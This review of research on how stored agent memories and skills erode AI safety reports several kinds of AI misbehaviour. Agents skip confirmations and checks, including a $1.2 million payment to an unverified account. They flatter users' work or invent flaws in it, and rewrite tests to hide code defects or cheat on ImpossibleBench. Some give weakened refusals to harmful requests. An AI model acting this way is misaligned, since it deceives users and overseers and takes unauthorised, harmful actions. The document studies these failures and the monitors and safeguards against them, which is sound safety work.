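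The labels are only hypotheses about causes. The judging model labeled a lesson as the cause if the agent's reasoning mentioned it or if the agent's actions followed its steps. But an agent can cite a lesson for something it would have done anyway, or be influenced by a lesson it never mentions. Confirming a cause requires an intervention, such as replacing the stored answers, as Xiong and colleagues did, or rerunning the task several times without the suspected lesson.

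Traces also cannot show the overall rate of harm. The analysis starts from failures, so it leaves out every task that the agent solved because of the memory, which can make the memory look entirely harmful. With ExpeL, the agent solved an average of about 62 of the 172 tasks that it usually failed without memory, and failed about 64 of the 649 that it usually solved.

Many of those failures would also have happened without any memory. An agent that solves a task 80% of the time will solve it three times in a row with probability 0.8³ ≈ 0.51, and will still fail one later run in five. When Lee and colleagues simply reran the agent without memory, it failed an average of 9.7% of the tasks it had usually solved. Harm from memory is only what exceeds that background rate:

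excess harm = regression with memory − regression in a rerun without memory

For WikiTrace, the difference is 4.5 − 9.7 = −5.2 points, so the agent broke fewer of these tasks with memory than without it. The judging model still traced 28 of WikiTrace's 46 failures to something in memory that the agent had followed.

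## Effects on safety and honesty

Guidance can help an agent finish its tasks and still make it behave worse. In one simulated test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted some old benchmark results for a user who told it to go ahead without checking. It saved a note that this user doesn't want to be asked for confirmation. In a later session, a user asked it to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. The agent applied the configuration without asking in all ten runs with the note and in none of the ten runs without it.

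This case comes from *The Memory Trap* by Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026). They call it a memory trap when an agent applies a memory from a harmless interaction too broadly and so behaves unsafely or unreliably. A filter for malicious text would not catch the note, because no attacker is involved, the user requested nothing harmful and the agent wrote the note itself. A system that selects lessons by task success alone might favour such a note, because an agent that never stops to ask may finish more tasks.

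### How the memories were formed

Each experiment has two sessions. In the first, the agent works through a scripted, harmless interaction. In the second, it gets a task where the preference or procedure from the first session doesn't apply. For this task, the agent has either no memory, the raw transcript of the first session, or a note the same model wrote about that session. The harness puts the memory directly into the context, so retrieval plays no part. The right behaviour in the second session is the same in all three conditions, so a rise in harmful behaviour must come from the memory.

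Liang and colleagues tested five Claude models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Two of their three settings use notes about what a user wanted. The third uses notes about how to repair software tests, and these notes are experience documents in the strict sense.

### Skipped confirmations and checks

The first sessions for the confirmation tests were 20 coding chores, such as deleting a to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to ask. The later tasks were 200 scenarios, half in coding and half in everyday life, in which the agent could find a reason to consult the user before acting. A judging model rated the stakes at a median of 2 out of 10 for the chores and 9 for the later scenarios. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent acted without asking, averaged over the coding and everyday scenarios.

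| Model | No memory (%) | Transcript (%) | Note (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5 | 33.4 | 80.1 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.5 | 17.0 | 53.5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8.2 | 11.4 | 38.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3 | 15.7 | 15.7 |
| Fable 5 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 4.9 |

Notes written from coding chores caused about as much harm in everyday scenarios as in coding ones. In one scenario, the agent cancelled a care visit without mentioning that the relative who would be there wasn't trained to give the patient's medication.

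Although the user had only asked the agent to stop interrupting, the notes also led the agent to skip checks that didn't involve the user. In another 100 scenarios, an optional check of this kind would have revealed the problem. With notes, Sonnet 4.6 skipped it in at least 66% of runs and Opus 4.7 in at least 35%, compared with under 1% without memory.

### Endorsing errors and rejecting sound work

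In the second setting, users described a painful event, such as failing an exam, and asked for kindness. The agent later assessed work it was told the user had written. With notes from these conversations, Sonnet 4.6 missed the error in 29.3% of incorrect mathematical solutions, up from 22.0% without them. It preferred the user's weaker poem in 55% of pairs, up from 21%. Judging poems is partly a matter of taste, so the smaller change in mathematics is clearer evidence of dishonest feedback. Across four tasks and five Claude models, the notes significantly shifted assessments in the user's favour in 14 of 20 comparisons.

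Other users described being hurt by feedback that had let errors through. With notes from those conversations, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in 60.5% of sound arguments, up from about 1%, which was a larger effect than that of the notes about kindness and in the opposite direction. This may be because 92% of these notes contained an explicit rule for evaluating the user's work, compared with 48% of the notes about kindness. Remembered information about a user can also affect factual answers. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes an agent that admitted a quotation might be misattributed but still presented Einstein as the quotation's main source.

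### Hiding defects and cheating on tests

In the third setting, the agent first worked through between one and 15 sessions of legitimate repairs. Each time, the code was correct and locked, but its test still expected an older behaviour, so the right fix was to update the test. The agent kept a note of what it learned. It then faced 50 cases in which the test was correct and the locked code had a defect, such as a permission check that gave an unknown role administrator rights. The agent should have left the test failing and reported the problem, but agents with notes often changed the test so that it no longer caught the defect.

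The same notes also affected behaviour on ImpossibleBench, a coding benchmark whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by violating the specification. The agent's instructions forbid changing the tests. The table compares the models with and without notes from ten repair sessions.

| Model | Hid the defect, no memory → note (%) | Increase in cheating on ImpossibleBench, all runs (points) | Cheating in finished runs, no memory → note (%) |
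|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11.0 → 78.0 | 4 | 60 → 60 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.2 → 82.3 | 16 | 30 → 49 |
| Opus 4.7 | 12.0 → 76.8 | 19 | 88 → 95 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.0 → 41.2 | 45 | 60 → 95 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0 → 5.3 | 1 | 22 → 34 |

GPT-5.6 hid the defect in 36% of runs without memory and in 96% of runs with a note. It declined to finish nearly all of its ImpossibleBench runs.

Liang and colleagues conclude that, among the Sonnet and Opus models, the stronger ones cheat more when given memory. Without memory, all four models cheated in 28% to 30% of runs. With notes, the cheating rate rose more for the newer model in each family, and Opus 4.8 went from 29% to 74%. The pattern doesn't extend to Fable 5, the strongest of the five models, which went only from 18% to 19%.

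The last column complicates the pattern further. A run that reached the limit of 300 messages counted as not cheating, and memory changed how often this happened. The overall rate is the share of runs that finished multiplied by the cheating rate among them. For Opus 4.8, the published figures imply:

without memory: 0.48 × 0.60 ≈ 0.29

with notes: 0.78 × 0.95 ≈ 0.74

Both factors rose. For Opus 4.7, the rate among finished runs rose by only 7 points, so most of its 19-point increase came from finishing more often. Cheating could explain why it finished more often, since an agent that forces a test to pass can stop work. Fable 5's rate among finished runs rose by 12 points, so it looks less resistant by this measure.

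Each model's results also depend on only six notes. Opus 4.8 hid the defect in 8.0% of runs with notes from five repair sessions, 41.2% with notes from ten and 17.8% with notes from fifteen. One or two unusually worded notes could produce swings like these.

### Writing a memory and acting on it

The harm can enter at two points, one of which is when the memory is written. Liang and colleagues count writing as a failure if the memory's wording covers situations in which the lesson from the first session isn't justified. For example, the user's "go ahead, no need to check with me" was recorded as "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". An agent that followed this note exactly would do harm in any situation where it ought to ask.

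An agent misapplies a memory if it acts on it in a situation that neither the original session nor the memory's wording covers. A transcript only records what happened, so any harm it causes must come from this kind of misapplication.

A judging model rated 93.0% of 599 permission notes as broader than the user's instruction. Giving Sonnet 4.6 the transcripts without notes still raised its rate of acting without asking from 0.5% to 33.4%, so better notes wouldn't remove the whole problem. On tasks where the user had approved a batch of decisions and one was wrong, the rate was about 83% with either transcripts or notes.

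Notes with narrower wording still led to unsafe actions in 79.1% of runs, compared with 86.0% for the broadest notes. This is weaker evidence than the transcripts, because many of the "narrow" notes may still have been broader than the original instruction. But GPT-5.6 showed a similar pattern. Only 15% of its permission notes contained a standing rule, compared with 69% to 94% for the Claude models, yet its notes still increased unsafe actions in all four comparisons.

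These rates don't show how often the failure happens in ordinary use. Liang and colleagues scripted the first sessions, simulated the high-stakes actions, and chose later tasks outside the memory's scope. The sessions were short, whereas a deployed agent may search through months of memories. Five of the six models are from Anthropic, where one of the four authors works. But the comparison with the no-memory condition is good evidence that the effect exists.

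### Earlier measurements of lost safety

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found in *Your Agent May Misevolve* that ordinary coding experience could weaken refusals. Their agent, which used Qwen3-Coder-480B, distilled strategies from three rounds of work on SWE-bench Verified. When asked to write harmful software, it refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of requests on which it produced the harmful result rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the strategies, it neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining 25%.

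They didn't test placebo text, so part of the fall in refusals might occur with any coding material in the context. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* They gave five models harmful requests from three benchmarks and counted the runs in which the agent took an unsafe action. The first figure below is an average of their published results.

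| What the agent received | Runs with an unsafe action (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.1 |
| Irrelevant text of the same length | 39.1 |
| Random harmless skills | 43.4 |
| Harmless skills that matched the request | 53.4 |

Only the matching skills raised the rate of unsafe actions, so added text alone can't explain the increase. They raised both that rate and accuracy on harmless tasks by 10.3 points. Skills written by experts had a similar effect. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) offers an explanation based on cases with ReasoningBank: experience written as actions to carry out can override safety constraints in a sensitive situation.

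Some of the increase may come from greater competence. A skill that explains how to operate an appliance helps with dangerous requests as well as safe ones, and an agent that gets further in a task has more chances to do something unsafe. In one example, however, an agent with the skill put a phone in a microwave even though it had recognised the danger. It had refused to do so without the skill.

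Safety can also decline as memory grows. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave office assistants the same test requests after different amounts of harmless work, and counted only violations that didn't occur without memory. In two simulated offices, the rate of these violations reached roughly 30% to 50% for systems that searched widely through old records, but stayed around 10% to 20% for one that kept to recent records. The researchers had picked requests that caused trouble in a pilot, so these rates are higher than a typical user would see.

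Summaries caused some of the violations. In one case, a system combined two employees' severance payments into a range of £15,000 to £25,000. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, which no source supported.

A single rewarded mistake can make an agent less safe. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent that behaved consistently until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had begun to associate refunds with good ratings, and its unsafe responses rose sharply. This was one simulation with ten test questions, so it shows that such a sudden change is possible but not how common it is.

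### Safeguards and their tests

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent that its memories are only for reference and that it must decide for itself. When Shao and colleagues did this, refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9% and harmful results fell from 20.6% to 13.1%. Both rates remained far from the agent's original levels.

Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TAME*, built a memory system that attaches a warning about possible risks to each lesson. It also estimates each lesson's usefulness, Q, and updates the estimate after every task that used the lesson:

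Q ← Q + 0.2 × c × (r − Q)

Here r is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and c is a model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how much the lesson contributed. A new lesson starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.6 if it is fully responsible for a success. Since r measures only task success, a risky lesson that works still moves up the ranking, with only the attached warning to make the agent cautious.

They ran TAME and several versions of ReasoningBank on harmless tasks in science, mathematics, tool use and coding, then froze the memory and tested how the models behaved. The trust score is the share of test items on safety, privacy, truthfulness, fairness and robustness that a model handled acceptably. The trust averages below weight the four task areas equally, and the accuracy averages weight the eight sets of tasks within those areas equally. Both weight the two models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.2, equally.

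| System | Trust before any memory (%) | Trust after the tasks (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | 71.2 | 67.0 | 77.1 |
| ReasoningBank with a safety prompt | 71.1 | 67.4 | 76.5 |
| ReasoningBank with an external guard | 74.5 | 73.4 | 74.3 |
| TAME | 73.5 | 72.4 | 79.2 |

Trust fell by about 1 point with TAME and about 4 with ReasoningBank, although more than half of ReasoningBank's loss came from GPT-5.2 on tool use. The guard preserved trust as well as TAME did but reduced accuracy. On coding with Qwen3-32B, where the risk was greatest, trust ended at 76.9% with the guard and 52.2% with TAME. There is little evidence that the warnings themselves help preserve trust. In a test on science questions with GPT-5.2, removing them lowered trust by at most 0.7 points.

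Checking actions just before the agent carries them out seems more effective. In the study of harmless skills, a guard that did this cut unsafe actions by 23.8 to 46.2 points, and the agents still did better on harmless tasks than without skills. Checking retrieved memories can catch problems even earlier. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that caught 97.0% and 98.4% of violations in their two simulated offices before the agent wrote its answer. Its published scores imply that roughly half of its alarms were false, so it would suit a system that can respond to alarms with little disruption, for example by answering without memory.

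Other safeguards correct the stored text, though researchers have tested them mainly on deliberately contaminated memories. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeEvolve, which checks a skill when the agent writes it and again when a later task retrieves it. SafeEvolve can delete or narrow unsafe steps but never adds text. Harm in later sessions fell from 21.3% to 4.0%. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a tool for correcting memories. With Qwen3-235B, misleading memories led to unsafe answers to 76.9% of questions in the third round. The rate was 45.4% with a safety prompt and 16.7% with both the prompt and the tool. On tasks that used other software, it was 83.1% with neither, 84.3% with the prompt and 70.0% with both.

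A safeguard against the memory trap would have to preserve the limits of a permission the user genuinely gave. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) proposes labelling each stored claim with its kind, its authority and the people it applies to, and treats permissions as the most binding kind. Liang and colleagues have suggested, but not tested, storing the scope with each memory and asking the user before a remembered preference authorises an irreversible action.

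### What people can catch by reading

People can read written guidance and delete a bad line. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) used an automatic optimiser to improve system prompts in environments where a model could score well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The optimised prompts described the exploits in plain language. When the researchers deleted those descriptions, the model behaved better and kept its legitimate gains.

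Reviewing a note's text works when the text describes the misconduct. A note that a user values speed, or that a test needs updating when it disagrees with locked code, describes nothing wrong, and even a reviewer who knew where it came from might well approve it. Liang and colleagues found that ratings of a note's breadth didn't consistently predict how much harm it caused, and they recommend auditing behaviour as well as text.

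Such an audit is fairly easy to run because the model is fixed. A developer can give the agent high-stakes tasks outside the note's original setting, with and without the note, and delete or rewrite the note if it makes the agent stop asking or checking. Choosing the tasks is harder, because someone has to think of, for example, testing a note about deleting files on a task that involves payments.
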